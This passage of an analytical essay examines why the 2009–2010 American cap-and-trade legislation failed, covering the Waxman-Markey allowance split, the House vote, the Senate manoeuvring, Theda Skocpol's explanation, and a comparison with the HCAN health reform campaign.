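| 2050 | 20% | 17% |

These goals cover the whole economy and count on other programmes besides the cap. The cap would have applied to sources of about 85 percent of American emissions and required cuts of 17 percent by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. The bill would also have required electricity suppliers to meet 20 percent of demand from renewable sources and energy savings by 2020 (Holt and Whitney, *Greenhouse Gas Legislation*, 2009). New coal plants would have had to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by half, or by 65 percent if they got their permits from 2020 onwards.

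Offsets made the cap considerably looser than it looked. Companies could use a combined 2 billion tons of offsets a year. In 2016, a power plant that emitted 100 tons could have covered 27 tons with offsets, half from American projects and half from abroad, and by 2050 the limit would have risen to 66 tons. If many of these offsets had turned out to be worthless, actual emissions would have gone well over the cap.

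### Who got the allowances

Waxman and Markey (2009), in *Proposed Allowance Allocation*, set out the split on 14 May. For 2016 it looked like this:

| Recipient or purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Local electricity distributors | 30% |
| Low- and moderate-income households | 15% |
| Energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition | just under 15% |
| Local gas distributors | 9% |
| State programmes for renewable energy and efficiency | 7.5% |
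| Coal plants that sell at market prices, and holders of long-term power contracts | 5% |
| Protection of tropical forests | 5% |
| Adaptation to climate change at home and abroad, and technology for other countries | 4% |
| Electric cars and other advanced vehicles | 3% |
| Oil refiners | 2% |
| Carbon capture at power plants | 2% |
| Users of heating oil and propane, through the states | 1.5% |
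| Energy research and job training | 1.5% |

The government would have auctioned 15 percent of the allowances and paid the proceeds to households, but given away nearly all the rest, although Obama had promised to auction all of them. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had cautiously welcomed the March draft but opposed the bill. Greenpeace's Damon Moglen attacked its "hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies" to dirty industries.

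The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act (Waxman-Markey)* (2009) described the same bill as mostly helping consumers, who by its count would get about 58 percent of the allowances between 2012 and 2050. The Pew Center was a founder of USCAP and had a strong reason to defend the bargain, but its arithmetic is fair, though limited. Regulated distributors would have held 39 percent of the allowances in 2016 and would have had to use them for their customers' benefit. Manufacturers, coal plants, contract holders and refiners would have received about 22 percent for themselves.

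However, about a third of the Pew Center's 58 percent was a dividend that households would have received mostly in the later years. The share of allowances auctioned would also have risen over time, from about 16 percent in 2016 to about 65 percent in 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. Over the whole period, the government would have given away 60 percent of allowances. Industry would therefore have gotten its help early, when members of Congress would next face voters, while much of the direct payment to the public would have depended on later Congresses keeping the law in place for a decade or two.

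### 219 to 212

The committee approved the bill on 21 May by 33 votes to 25. By then it had grown to nearly 1,000 pages, compared with 58 for McCain and Lieberman's 2003 bill. Parr said he had barely understood the bill, even though he "basically wrote it."

Opponents had been spending heavily for months. The oil and gas industries spent $44.5 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2009, though not all of it on this bill. Fossil fuel companies had spent another $76.1 million on negative advertising by late April. USCAP itself spent nearly $2.7 million on climate lobbying over three years.

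The White House stepped up its lobbying as the floor vote approached. Obama spent much of the congressional picnic on 25 June in the Oval Office, talking to undecided members one at a time. The next day, hours before the vote, the bill's managers added a 300-page amendment.

The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records 211 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favour, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. If the eight Republicans had voted with their party, the bill would have lost by 211 to 220. Half of them came from districts that leaned Democratic, according to ratings by the election blog Swing State Project, so their votes aren't much evidence that business support had moved Republicans in general.

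Skocpol mistakenly dates the vote to 29 June. The Clerk of the House's official list of votes for those weeks, *Roll 400*, dates it to 26 June and shows no votes between then and 7 July.

In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, the first economy-wide cap on emissions to pass either chamber of Congress. Few people outside Washington had followed it. In a Rasmussen poll that May, only 24 percent of Americans could say that cap and trade had to do with the environment.

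### The publicity campaigns

The largest attempt to change that came from former vice president Al Gore, whose Alliance for Climate Protection launched a campaign called "We" in 2008. The group announced plans to spend $300 million over three years and recruit ten million volunteers. It hired an advertising firm and relied mostly on television. One advertisement showed Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, next to Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker.

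Bartosiewicz and Miley found that the group spent far less than the $300 million, though later writers sometimes treat that figure as money spent. It spent $34 million on advertising and promotion in 2009, including $18.8 million while the House was drafting its bill, and less than $2 million in 2010.

In March 2009, only weeks before Waxman's committee voted, the Alliance also sent eighty newly recruited organisers to states such as North Carolina, Indiana, Michigan and Florida, where they held dozens of town hall meetings. It increased its campaign and field staff to 240 for the Senate campaign.

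Clean Energy Works, the environmental groups' joint campaign for the Senate bill, started even later, a few months after the House vote. More than sixty environmental, labour and religious organisations took part, and Paul Tewes, who had run Obama's 2008 campaign in Iowa, led it. Tewes told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the campaign received up to $50 million, mainly from the Sea Change Foundation and the Energy Foundation, and that the environmental groups spent another $50 million of their own on the Senate effort. Both figures are his estimates, and nobody has published full accounts.

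About 60 percent of the money paid for media, mostly television. If the total was $50 million, that left about $20 million for everything else, including some 200 people in more than two dozen states, among them Arkansas, Michigan and Ohio, or about eight people per state. They worked to generate local support and gathered information about senators, but Tewes described the mission as creating "an atmosphere" in which senators would feel more comfortable voting for something. It was a fairly thin grassroots operation with a fixed end date.

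The campaign said little about the climate. In March 2009 the White House had given environmental groups a single page of advice, and Betsy Taylor of 1Sky remembered it as telling them to talk about jobs and the economy instead. Clean Energy Works adopted the slogan "More jobs. Less Pollution. Greater Security" and claimed that the law would create 1.9 million jobs. The League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy* cites "multiple analyses" for nearly 2 million, including the effect of Obama's economic stimulus. But David Di Martino, who ran communications for Clean Energy Works, later admitted that the campaign had cobbled its number together from several reports. By the autumn its own polling favoured national security as the lead argument, and it sent military veterans on bus tours.

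### The summer of 2009

Opponents reached the public first. House Republicans' campaign committee ran advertisements against swing-district Democrats who had voted for the bill, and conservative commentators warned of a "light switch tax" of up to $3,100 per household a year. Three days after the vote, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI, 2009) reported that the EPA's estimate was $80 to $111.

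During the August recess, protesters from the new Tea Party movement filled congressional town hall meetings and denounced members who had voted for the bill as "cap and traitors". The movement had formed to oppose Obama's stimulus and had both local activists and rich backers, including the Koch brothers, who owned an energy conglomerate. Fox News covered it heavily. Nathan Willcox of Environment America, a federation of state environmental groups, said that campaigners had not expected cap and trade to "become this evil thing" at such meetings.

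The business side of the coalition was weakening too. On the day of the House vote, Caterpillar withdrew its support over provisions that affected manufacturers. ConocoPhillips came out against the bill because it gave refiners too few allowances.

In the Senate, Democrats and the two independents who sided with them had exactly 60 seats, so they could not lose a single vote without Republican help. Several of them did not support cap and trade. After the Senate's vote that April, using a budget bill was no longer realistic. The House majority's geography was also a disadvantage in the Senate, because California, New York and Massachusetts had supplied 67 House votes but had only six senators between them.

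Early in 2009, John McCain and Joe Lieberman had come close to unveiling a new bill, but McCain faced a hard primary in Arizona and dropped out.

### Two Senate bills

Barbara Boxer, the California Democrat who chaired the Senate's environment committee, took up the task instead. In July she put off the bill until after the summer recess because health care came first and Reid was not pressing for speed. Environmental groups publicly supported the delay. They expected the Senate to finish the health bill by August and the climate bill before December's UN climate summit in Copenhagen, but it did neither.

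John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 30 September. It was somewhat stricter than the House version, requiring a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020 and auctioning about twice the share of allowances in 2016. The Republicans on Boxer's committee boycotted the vote on 5 November, and the bill passed 11 to 1. Max Baucus, a Democrat from coal-rich Montana, cast the only vote against it.

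By then Kerry had turned to a different plan. On 11 October he and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, announced in *The New York Times* that they would work together on a climate law. Lieberman soon joined them. The three offered Republicans more nuclear power, natural gas and offshore oil drilling in return for a cap on emissions. Danielle Rosengarten Vogel, a Lieberman aide who helped draft the bill, said Reid had promised to take it straight to the Senate floor. This would avoid another committee fight, though other committees could still have reopened any deal the three had made to win a senator's vote.

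They also offered a concession on the EPA, and all three bills of this period did so to some degree:

- The House bill barred the agency from using several of its main powers over greenhouse gases, and a plant would not have needed a federal permit merely because it emitted them.
- Boxer's bill limited the agency too, but plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons a year could still have needed permits.
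- The final bill from Kerry and Lieberman restricted the EPA and the states further than the House bill had.

The bargain appealed to companies because they wanted one set of rules. For the environmental groups, giving up the EPA's authority was the riskiest concession. That authority already existed and did not require 60 Senate votes, so if the cap later proved weak, the groups would have given away the main alternative to it.

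The White House publicly supported the climate bill but kept its distance. In the autumn Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, told environmental leaders that the bill depended on the outcome of the health bill. Steve Cochran of EDF recalled that Emanuel also told them to find some Republicans. In December Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced a rival cap-and-dividend bill, which the large environmental groups opposed.

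In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, won the late Edward Kennedy's Senate seat in Massachusetts. Democrats now needed at least one Republican vote even if all their own senators voted yes. In February ConocoPhillips left USCAP, as did BP America and Caterpillar, which had been among its ten founding companies. Parr said that the remaining members no longer lobbied as a group and that the bill had become so complicated that DuPont couldn't tell what it would cost the company.

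### April to July 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico caused an enormous spill. The disaster might have helped a different climate bill, but this bill appealed to Republicans partly because it proposed a large expansion of offshore drilling.

Two days later Reid announced that immigration reform would come before climate. Graham, already unhappy with how Democratic leaders had handled the bill, withdrew. The immediate cause of his withdrawal seems to have been Reid's announcement, not the spill.

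Kerry and Lieberman went ahead in May with a 987-page draft called the American Power Act. Like the House bill, it aimed to cut emissions 17 percent by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. The economist Robert Stavins calculated that 82 percent of the allowances would have gone to consumers and public purposes, according to Grist's *American Power Act allowance allocation*. By the middle of the month, members of that Congress had introduced nine stand-alone proposals on greenhouse gases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market-Based Greenhouse Gas Control* (2010). No Republican senator supported the draft, though the sponsors had at various times hoped for Richard Lugar of Indiana, McCain and Collins.

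Obama met with a group of senators for ninety minutes on 29 June, still arguing for a price on carbon. Kerry and Lieberman tried a smaller bill covering only electric utilities, but it also failed to attract enough support. On 22 July Reid and the Senate Democrats announced that they would not pursue climate legislation before the summer recess. Since Reid never called a vote, there is no record of how many senators would have backed the bill. In August and September senators proposed a few narrower measures, including tax incentives for clean energy from Jeff Bingaman and Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, but the Senate did not seriously consider any of them.

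## Skocpol's explanation of 2013

Early in 2011, about half a year after the Senate gave up on the climate bill, Lee Wasserman and Nicholas Lemann commissioned two reports on why it had failed. Wasserman directed the Rockefeller Family Fund, which makes grants to environmental campaigns, and Lemann was dean of the Columbia School of Journalism. They asked Bartosiewicz and Miley to reconstruct the events of 2009 and 2010, and Skocpol, who had written a book about the collapse of Bill Clinton's health plan, to analyse the politics. Both reports came out in January 2013, and hers caused a stir among environmentalists, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*.

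Her argument has four premises:

1. Republicans in Congress had stopped voting for environmental laws well before 2009, and the campaign could have seen this in published figures.
2. USCAP tied the environmental groups to the bargain much more tightly than it tied the companies.
3. A bargain negotiated in advance may pass a parliament, but it fits Congress badly.
4. Advertising doesn't move legislators unless organised groups in their states and districts back it up.

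She concludes that only a broad popular movement, working together with negotiators in Washington, could get a carbon cap through Congress.

Skocpol concedes that the failure is in one respect easy to explain, because the bill needed 60 votes and Democrats from coal and oil states were never going to supply their share. She is more interested in why the attempt left its supporters worse off than before, with a mobilised opposition and a Republican Party that would no longer discuss the subject.

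### What the Fund had at stake

The Rockefeller Family Fund was not a neutral sponsor of the inquiry into the failure of cap and trade, because it had already backed the rival policy, cap and dividend. Wasserman told Skocpol that the fund had spent about $1 million to encourage about a dozen state groups to work on the idea in January 2009. The inquiry's best-known report recommended cap and dividend, and Wasserman sat on the panel that discussed the report at Harvard in February 2013.

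Skocpol discloses the $1 million in an endnote and says that the Fund left the contents entirely to her. She put more of her own time and money into the work than she had planned. She considers the Fund's campaign too small and too late, and remarks that a foundation "cannot be the only national focal point". Nothing suggests that the Fund dictated her conclusions. But a sponsor can influence an inquiry through its choice of author, and Skocpol had already written *Diminished Democracy*, a book about the decline of mass-membership groups in American civic life, so she could be expected to look for a lack of organisers. Her remedy therefore calls for more caution than her voting data, which anyone can check.

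Bartosiewicz and Miley, who also had full editorial freedom, interviewed more than 75 people, including congressional staff and the heads of nearly all the large environmental groups. Skocpol did fewer interviews and drew on theirs, Pooley's book and her own earlier research on the Tea Party.

The two reports agree on most of the events but not on what mattered most. Bartosiewicz and Miley give considerable weight to the bad economy and Obama's decision to put health care first, explanations that Skocpol largely rejects. They also emphasise tactical errors, such as starting the Senate campaign late and failing to prepare for a backlash after the House vote, and pay more attention to how few funders controlled the money. In their account, a better-run campaign would at least have had a better chance, whereas in Skocpol's it would have failed for the same reasons.

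They are also less confident about grassroots organising. They write that a groundswell of public support "may not have been enough to turn the tide", and congressional staff told them they doubted any amount of support would have been enough.

### The missing Republicans

Most of Skocpol's evidence on Republicans comes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that has graded members of Congress since 1970. Each year environmental leaders choose a set of important votes, and a member's score is the percentage of those votes on which they took the League's side. Skocpol averaged each party's scores across both chambers and calculated the gap between the parties.

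| Year | Democratic average minus Republican average | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 | – |
| 1980 | 13.5 | down 10.5 |
| 1990 | 29 | up 15.5 |
| 2000 | 63.5 | up 34.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 | up 10 |

The acid rain law passed in 1990, just before the gap opened, so EDF and its allies were copying a method that had worked in a different Congress.

The gap is a poor measure of how many Republican votes had disappeared, though, because Democrats moved too. In the similar figures from Bartosiewicz and Miley, the gap grew by 47 points between 1973 and 2004. Republican support fell by 17 points, while Democratic support rose by 30, from 56 to 86 percent. The League also began to grade more votes on climate change in the 1990s, so the later scores partly measure a different and more divisive set of issues. The Republican average alone is more useful. According to Skocpol, it was last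 above 30 in 1990 and soon fell mostly below 20, and in several years the party's congressional leaders scored zero or close to it.

Republican voters had not moved nearly as far. Between the mid-1990s and 2006, Democrats and Republicans differed by only 10 to 15 points when Gallup asked whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment. Skocpol infers that the pressure on Republican politicians came from elsewhere, particularly industry, anti-tax groups and conservative think tanks. She cites a study by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman of 141 books sceptical of environmentalism, published between 1972 and 2005. Of these, 130 were sponsored by think tanks or written by people with ties to them. Skocpol treats the books as a sign of a large and well-funded effort, but does not claim that members of Congress read them.

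The campaign had relied heavily on John McCain, whose voting scores were well above his party's average when he sponsored his first climate bills. From 2007 to 2009 his scores were below even those of the Republican leaders, and in 2008 he chose Sarah Palin, an open sceptic of climate science, as his running mate. Skocpol thinks the environmentalists either didn't notice the change or preferred to ignore it. His 2007 and 2008 scores may be low partly because he missed votes while campaigning for president. He evidently hadn't given up on climate legislation entirely, because he came close to introducing another bill with Lieberman in early 2009.

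In July 2010 Fred Krupp visited McCain to make a last appeal. According to Pooley, McCain said he might change his mind if Obama approached him personally. Skocpol finds this thoroughly implausible. McCain was facing a primary challenge from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host, and she thinks Hayworth worried him far more than any slight from the president.

In March 2004, 26 percent of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming. By March 2007, after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a stark report from the UN's climate panel, 41 percent did. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined many polls into a quarterly index of concern, which peaked in mid-2007 and declined through 2008. Doubts about climate science grew most among Republicans.

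Skocpol blames conservative media, above all Fox News. The political scientist Frederick Mayer counted 39 Fox stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Early in the evening of 2 February 2007, Fox covered the UN climate panel's report straightforwardly, but later that evening it featured scientists who accused the panel of distorting its findings for political reasons. Mayer found no straightforward reports on Fox after that. To Skocpol, this looks like a deliberate decision to prevent a consensus from forming among Republican voters.

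The claim about Fox is the weakest part of Skocpol's case on Republicans. Fox's coverage and its viewers' opinions changed at about the same time, which doesn't establish that one caused the other. Brulle and colleagues found no independent effect of media coverage. In their data, the strongest influence on public concern was what politicians said and how they voted, which probably reached the public through the media. So Fox may mainly have amplified a message that Republican politicians were already sending. Either way, the voters who choose Republican candidates were turning against climate policy well before Obama took office.

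**Primaries.** The Tea Party gave those voters a way to punish politicians. Skocpol and her co-author Vanessa Williamson counted about 900 local groups that met regularly, and national organisations with wealthy donors could add millions of dollars in advertising. Turnout in primaries is low, so a committed minority can decide them. A Republican who is safe in November can still lose the nomination, as Senator Bob Bennett of Utah and Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina did in 2010.

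Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the climate bill, also lost his party's nomination. He was the favourite for an open Senate seat until Christine O'Donnell beat him in the primary, and she then lost the general election. The Tea Party had lost Republicans a seat, but Skocpol argues that this hardly mattered, because other Republicans now knew they could lose a nomination for compromising. However, Castle's defeat cannot explain the Senate's inaction, since it came in September, two months after Reid had given up. Bennett's defeat in May is a better example.

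The Republican votes were not clearly gone before 2009. Lindsey Graham negotiated for half a year, and Susan Collins sponsored her own carbon cap. The campaign needed only a handful of Republican senators, and party averages are a poor guide to how so few people will vote. The Tea Party also emerged only in February 2009, a month after USCAP published its Blueprint. But the figures do show that the campaign was unlikely to succeed. They also suggest that chief executives were the wrong people to improve its chances, because Republican politicians increasingly had more to fear from their own primary voters than from business.

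### An unequal partnership

Many USCAP companies belonged to trade associations that opposed the bill. Skocpol does not accuse them of bad faith. She writes that executives are supposed to protect their firms' profits, and that belonging to both sides let them bet on both outcomes.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would be attractive. Suppose a strict climate law would cost a company $40 million a year, a lenient one would cost it $10 million, and either bill has a 50 percent chance of passing. If the company stays out of the talks and the bill is strict, its expected cost is $20 million a year. If it joins the talks and secures a lenient bill, that falls to $5 million. If it also helps a trade association cut the bill's chances to 30 percent, it falls to $3 million. Even a company that wants no law at all therefore has reason to join the talks and then help defeat the bill.

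The environmental groups could not do anything similar. They couldn't campaign for a stricter bill because the coalition would fall apart unless they defended whatever they agreed to. They also needed a law much more than the companies did. Skocpol argues that in such negotiations the needier and less flexible side will give way "again and again", citing the groups' retreats on free allowances and offsets. Krupp was in an especially weak position because he had built his career on the idea that deals with business could save the environment.

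She contrasts this with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a network of unions and community groups that campaigned for the 2010 health law. HCAN's members all committed to the same principles.

The argument is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, an environmental group could leave the coalition. The National Wildlife Federation did so in January 2009, and the coalition still published the Blueprint, though it would probably not have survived the loss of EDF or the NRDC. Second, the companies' incentives depended on what would happen without a law, which Skocpol says little about. Suppose that if no law passes, the EPA will impose rules that cost the company in the example $15 million a year. Its expected cost is then $12.5 million if it leaves the bill's chances at 50 percent and $13.5 million if it helps cut them to 30 percent, so it is better off supporting the law. The partnership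 was thus less lopsided while companies took the threat of EPA rules seriously, and more lopsided once they thought Congress or a later president would restrain the agency.

### A bargain made for a parliament

In many parliamentary systems, Skocpol argues, representatives of business, labour and advocacy groups can settle a policy among themselves and hand it to the government, and the governing party or coalition then makes its members vote for it. Nobody has that power in Congress. Members answer to their own states and districts, committee chairs expect to write their own bills, and the president can't order either chamber to act. USCAP's members spent two years on emissions targets and allowance shares, believing Congress would need to add only finishing touches. But every committee and every undecided member could reopen the deal.

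Skocpol's precedent is Clinton's 1993 health plan. By her account, 500 representatives of organised interests worked on it in private for months and produced a 1,243-page bill. Business groups and health providers then lobbied against the parts they disliked, whether or not they had taken part in that work, and the plan failed.

The acid rain law is a counterexample, since a deal among insiders passed both chambers easily in 1990. The 2009 House bill is a partial one, because it followed the Blueprint's targets closely. Skocpol treats the House vote as a fluke that depended on a large Democratic majority and Nancy Pelosi's exceptional control over it. That is fair, but Congress had the same independent committees and local loyalties in 1990. Since then, it was mainly the Republican Party that had changed. Skocpol more or less acknowledges this when she writes that such bargaining rarely works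 in the United States and "certainly cannot succeed amidst ideological polarization". The structure of Congress makes negotiated deals fragile, but it probably would not have defeated this one if her first premise had not also been true.

### Advertising without organisation

Skocpol describes a strict division of labour in the campaign. Experts and executives worked out the law, while pollsters and advertising writers tried to make the public generally favourable towards it. The public was "a kind of background chorus", with no part in deciding the law's contents.

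This shaped the advertisements, which rarely named an opponent, avoided party politics and asked Americans to act together on a vaguely described problem. In the summer of 2008, EDF's communications director told a retreat of cap-and-trade supporters that people cared more about jobs, petrol prices and their families than about the climate. Skocpol treats this as obvious. The campaign responded by talking about green jobs and energy independence, but it did not change the policy to help families with their bills, so the advertisements had little to offer them. Opponents could tell a family that cap-and-trade would cost it up to $3,100 a year, and the false precision of that figure made it more effective than a promise of a cleaner economy.

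Skocpol's larger claim is that members of Congress pay little attention to polls, because support can be broad without affecting how anyone votes. They notice people in their own state who are organised, have leaders and will keep pressing them. On this view, a few hundred persistent constituents may have much more influence than a five-point shift in a national poll, which would achieve almost nothing.

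Skocpol overstates how much the campaign spent on advertising. She writes that Clean Energy Works put about $50 million into mass advertising, but its director estimated that it raised at most that much for all its work and spent no more than $30 million on media. She also blames USCAP for wasting millions on advertising that separate organisations ran. These corrections weaken the impression that supporters had spent lavishly on mass persuasion, though they don't show that the advertisements worked.

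Bartosiewicz and Miley provide better evidence that organising was a real alternative. 1Sky, a coalition founded in 2007, had 643 partner organisations at its peak, including youth, labour and religious groups. In its first two years it deployed some 2,300 volunteers in 29 states. Its total revenue over about three years was only $5 million. The Energy Foundation gave it a single grant of $200,000, and 1Sky says Sea Change and other large funders turned it down. Early in 2009 one funder told 1Sky's co-founder Betsy Taylor, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference."

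But 1Sky also gave insiders reason to be wary. Its members wanted emissions 25 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, far stricter than anything the House could pass, and many disliked cap and trade. In 2010 the coalition opposed the Kerry-Lieberman bill because the bill would have taken away the EPA's authority. More money would have made 1Sky stronger, but it might well have used that strength against the bill. Skocpol proposes that organisers and negotiators work out the goal together from the start, so that the organisers have a reason to stay when the negotiators compromise.

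### Cap and dividend as a basis for a coalition

Skocpol proposes cap and dividend, with a separate trust fund to hold the revenue until it is paid to citizens. Her main example is the Cantwell-Collins bill, the Carbon Limits and Energy for America's Renewal (CLEAR) Act. The 39-page bill aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. It let only companies that produced or imported fossil fuels trade the permits, which excluded Wall Street firms.

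A family of four would have received an average of about $1,100 a year between 2012 and 2030, or $275 a person. For a country of 310 million people, that comes to roughly $85 billion a year. The cheques would have equalled 4.4 percent of income for a family with an income of $25,000 and 0.7 percent for one with $150,000.

The $1,100 is the size of the cheques and not the family's gain, since energy prices would have risen too. The two power plants from the first section show how this works. With 160 allowances auctioned at $20, the plants pay $3,200 for allowances and $800 for actual cuts. Suppose they pass the whole $4,000 on to 40 households, which get the $3,200 back in equal cheques:

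- A household with average energy use pays $100 more, gets $80 back and loses $20.
- A household that uses half as much pays $50 more and gains $30.
- A household that uses one and a half times the average pays $150 more and loses $70.

The average household must lose a little, because somebody has to pay for the cuts. Most households can still gain if a minority uses far more energy than everyone else. Skocpol expects most to gain, with the poorest gaining the most relative to their incomes. Environmentalists could then promise people money instead of jobs that might not appear. She thinks unions, churches and associations of older people might join a campaign for such a law, although few of them would campaign for a carbon market.

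She also expects the law, once in force, to create supporters who will defend it, which political scientists call **policy feedback**. Her model is Social Security, the federal pension programme, which made older Americans better off and more politically active, and which they have defended ever since. Citizens who receive carbon cheques could similarly resist attempts to abolish them. Environmental groups could ask supporters to donate part of each cheque, and companies could advertise efficient appliances when the money arrived, as a way to keep more of next year's cheque. Alaska already pays residents an annual dividend from oil royalties.

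Policy feedback can help a law survive only after it has passed, because people don't defend cheques they have never received. Unlike a pension, a carbon dividend is also supposed to shrink. If the number of allowances followed the CLEAR Act's targets, it would fall by almost 80 percent between 2020 and 2050, and the price would have to rise nearly fivefold to keep the total payout the same. Skocpol claims only that the system would reduce inequality "for some years".

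She acknowledges that the proposal also has a political drawback. Selling every permit leaves negotiators with no free allowances to offer a coal-state senator or a worried utility. She expects carbon-intensive companies to fight the idea, some unions to side with them, and many politicians to dislike having nothing to hand out.

Some signs suggested that cap and dividend could attract people whom cap and trade did not. Congressional and White House staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the large environmental groups had missed a chance to engage several undecided senators, including Evan Bayh of Indiana and Claire McCaskill of Missouri. In one poll 71 percent of Republicans favoured the plan, though by Skocpol's own standard a poll like that shouldn't count for much. Harvard Magazine reported that Mike Tidwell, who ran a regional climate group, said at the Harvard symposium that conservative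 farmers in Nebraska understood cap and dividend but not cap and trade.

The large groups saw it as a threat. Taylor recalled Krupp telling her at a 2008 retreat that it "would be a disaster" if 1Sky took up the idea.

### What she does not claim

Skocpol calls the Cantwell-Collins bill unrealistic for 2009 or 2010, because it arrived late and had no movement behind it, and she doesn't endorse its particular provisions. She uses it to illustrate a kind of politics that would take years to build, and she did not expect a good opportunity to pass a carbon cap until after 2016.

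She also doesn't want environmentalists to abandon Washington for purely local work. She thinks state laws and campus campaigns are valuable but can't change energy use across a whole economy. She criticises groups to the left of USCAP for never asking whether they could have helped pass a basic law and strengthened it later.

Skocpol also writes that compromises with willing companies "will still be necessary" and that alliances between unlikely partners sometimes work very well. She would prefer USCAP's members to rethink their approach, but if they insisted on another round of bargaining, other groups could organise around a different version of the cap at the same time. Funders could then support several coalitions, as long as they all pushed Congress in roughly the same direction.

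## The comparison with the health reform campaign

Skocpol's main evidence for funding organisers outside Washington is the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed in March 2010. Health reform and the carbon cap went before the same Congress. Tea Party protesters attacked both in August 2009, and Scott Brown's election in January 2010 cost the Democrats their sixtieth Senate seat. Skocpol thinks the health law still passed partly because Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a network of unions and community groups, kept pressing Democrats to pass it, while the carbon cap had no such network.

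### Atlantic's choice in 2008

HCAN got most of its money from Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free shop magnate Chuck Feeney. Atlantic had no programme on health reform, but its president, Gara LaMarche, thought a Democratic victory in 2008 would create a rare opportunity, and in 2007 the foundation paid two groups to draw up plans.

FamiliesUSA, an established advocate for health consumers, proposed to work in fifteen battleground states. It would publicize the advantages of reform and build broad coalitions without asking partners to agree on what the law should contain.

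HCAN's plan covered all fifty states. It would link existing unions and community groups and have them press nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already supported reform. Member groups would first have to sign a detailed set of common principles.

Atlantic chose HCAN and gave it $27 million between 2008 and 2010, out of the campaign's total budget of $47 million. Other foundations contributed $6 million, individual donors $6 million and the member groups $9 million. (The parts add up to $48 million because of rounding.) Groups on the steering committee had to assign two staff members to the campaign and put in at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash. HCAN reduced the cash requirement for some smaller minority-led groups.

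Atlantic's money came early and with few conditions. Benjamin Soskis found in *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, a study for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Atlantic paid up front rather than in instalments that depended on results. By October 2008 more than 70 members of Congress, including then-Senator Obama, had signed HCAN's principles. Eventually 139 representatives and 17 senators signed.

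HCAN eventually worked in 43 states, mostly through local groups under contract. It paid each group a set amount for a certain number of phone calls to Congress, meetings with politicians or press conferences. Because these groups already had members and often knew the local legislators, HCAN could grow quickly. It did less well in states that had few such groups. According to Marc Stier, who ran the Pennsylvania campaign, the groups also learned to put on whatever events kept the money coming, and everyone had a reason to exaggerate what they had achieved.

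The health and climate campaigns had more similar budgets than Skocpol's account might suggest, since it can leave the impression that health reformers organised while climate campaigners advertised. According to Soskis, HCAN spent a little under $20 million on paid media and just over $17 million on field operations. Clean Energy Works, the environmental groups' joint campaign for the Senate bill, had roughly $20 million left after its media spending, if its director's estimates are right. So the climate campaign probably didn't fail for lack of field money in the last year. But HCAN had started at least a year earlier, and it passed 90 percent of its field money to groups with roots in their states.

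Most American foundations could not have made Atlantic's grant. Atlantic was based in Bermuda, so American limits on foundation lobbying did not apply to it, and HCAN, as a 501(c)(4) group, could lobby without limit. An American foundation could have paid to recruit and train the same people, but not to have them call Congress about a particular bill.

### The public option

HCAN's best-known demand was the public option, a government-run insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. The political scientist Jacob Hacker had proposed it, and by 2007, before HCAN launched, the three leading Democratic presidential candidates had included a version in their health plans.

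The demand was meant to prevent a split on the left. Many progressives wanted a single-payer system, in which the government insures everyone, and their opposition had hurt Bill Clinton's plan in 1993–94. The public option gave them something to campaign for in a bill that otherwise relied on private insurers. It was also close enough to the Democratic consensus for legislators to take it seriously, which is why Skocpol places HCAN at "the left edge of the possible". (Bartosiewicz and Miley write that HCAN's principles called for single-payer insurance. This appears to be a mistake, since HCAN had to work hard to persuade single-payer supporters to accept less.)

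People who worked on the bill disagree about whether the demand for a public option helped. Chris Jennings, who advised the White House on health reform, told Soskis that it gave conservative Democrats something to remove from the bill so they could justify voting for the rest. A senior congressional aide recalled that progressives got more money for children's health insurance in return for giving it up. But Wendell Primus, who advised Speaker Nancy Pelosi on health, thought the public option had drawn too much attention away from the size of the subsidies and the expansion of Medicaid, the insurance programme for the poor.

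Former senator Tom Daschle has written that the White House and the Senate Finance Committee gave up the public option as early as July 2009, as part of a deal in which hospitals accepted $155 billion in cost reductions over ten years. If so, HCAN spent months campaigning for something that insiders had already traded away. The health campaign also involved closed-door bargains with industry, and its organisers had no more control over them than 1Sky had over USCAP's.

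### After Scott Brown's election

When Brown won on 19 January 2010, the House and the Senate had each passed a health bill, but Democrats no longer had the 60 votes to get a merged version through the Senate. Rahm Emanuel and Vice President Joe Biden suggested settling for a smaller bill. Some progressives, including former Vermont governor Howard Dean, had wanted to kill the bill and start over once it was clear the public option would not survive.

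Until then HCAN had insisted on the public option, and earlier in January it had spent $400,000 on an advertisement for it, against the White House's wishes. In the final weeks it dropped the demand but kept campaigning. Its local groups pressed House Democrats, especially first-term members, to vote for the compromise, and urged senators to pass the final changes through reconciliation. In February some of its members marched from Philadelphia to Washington for a rally in a Senate office building.

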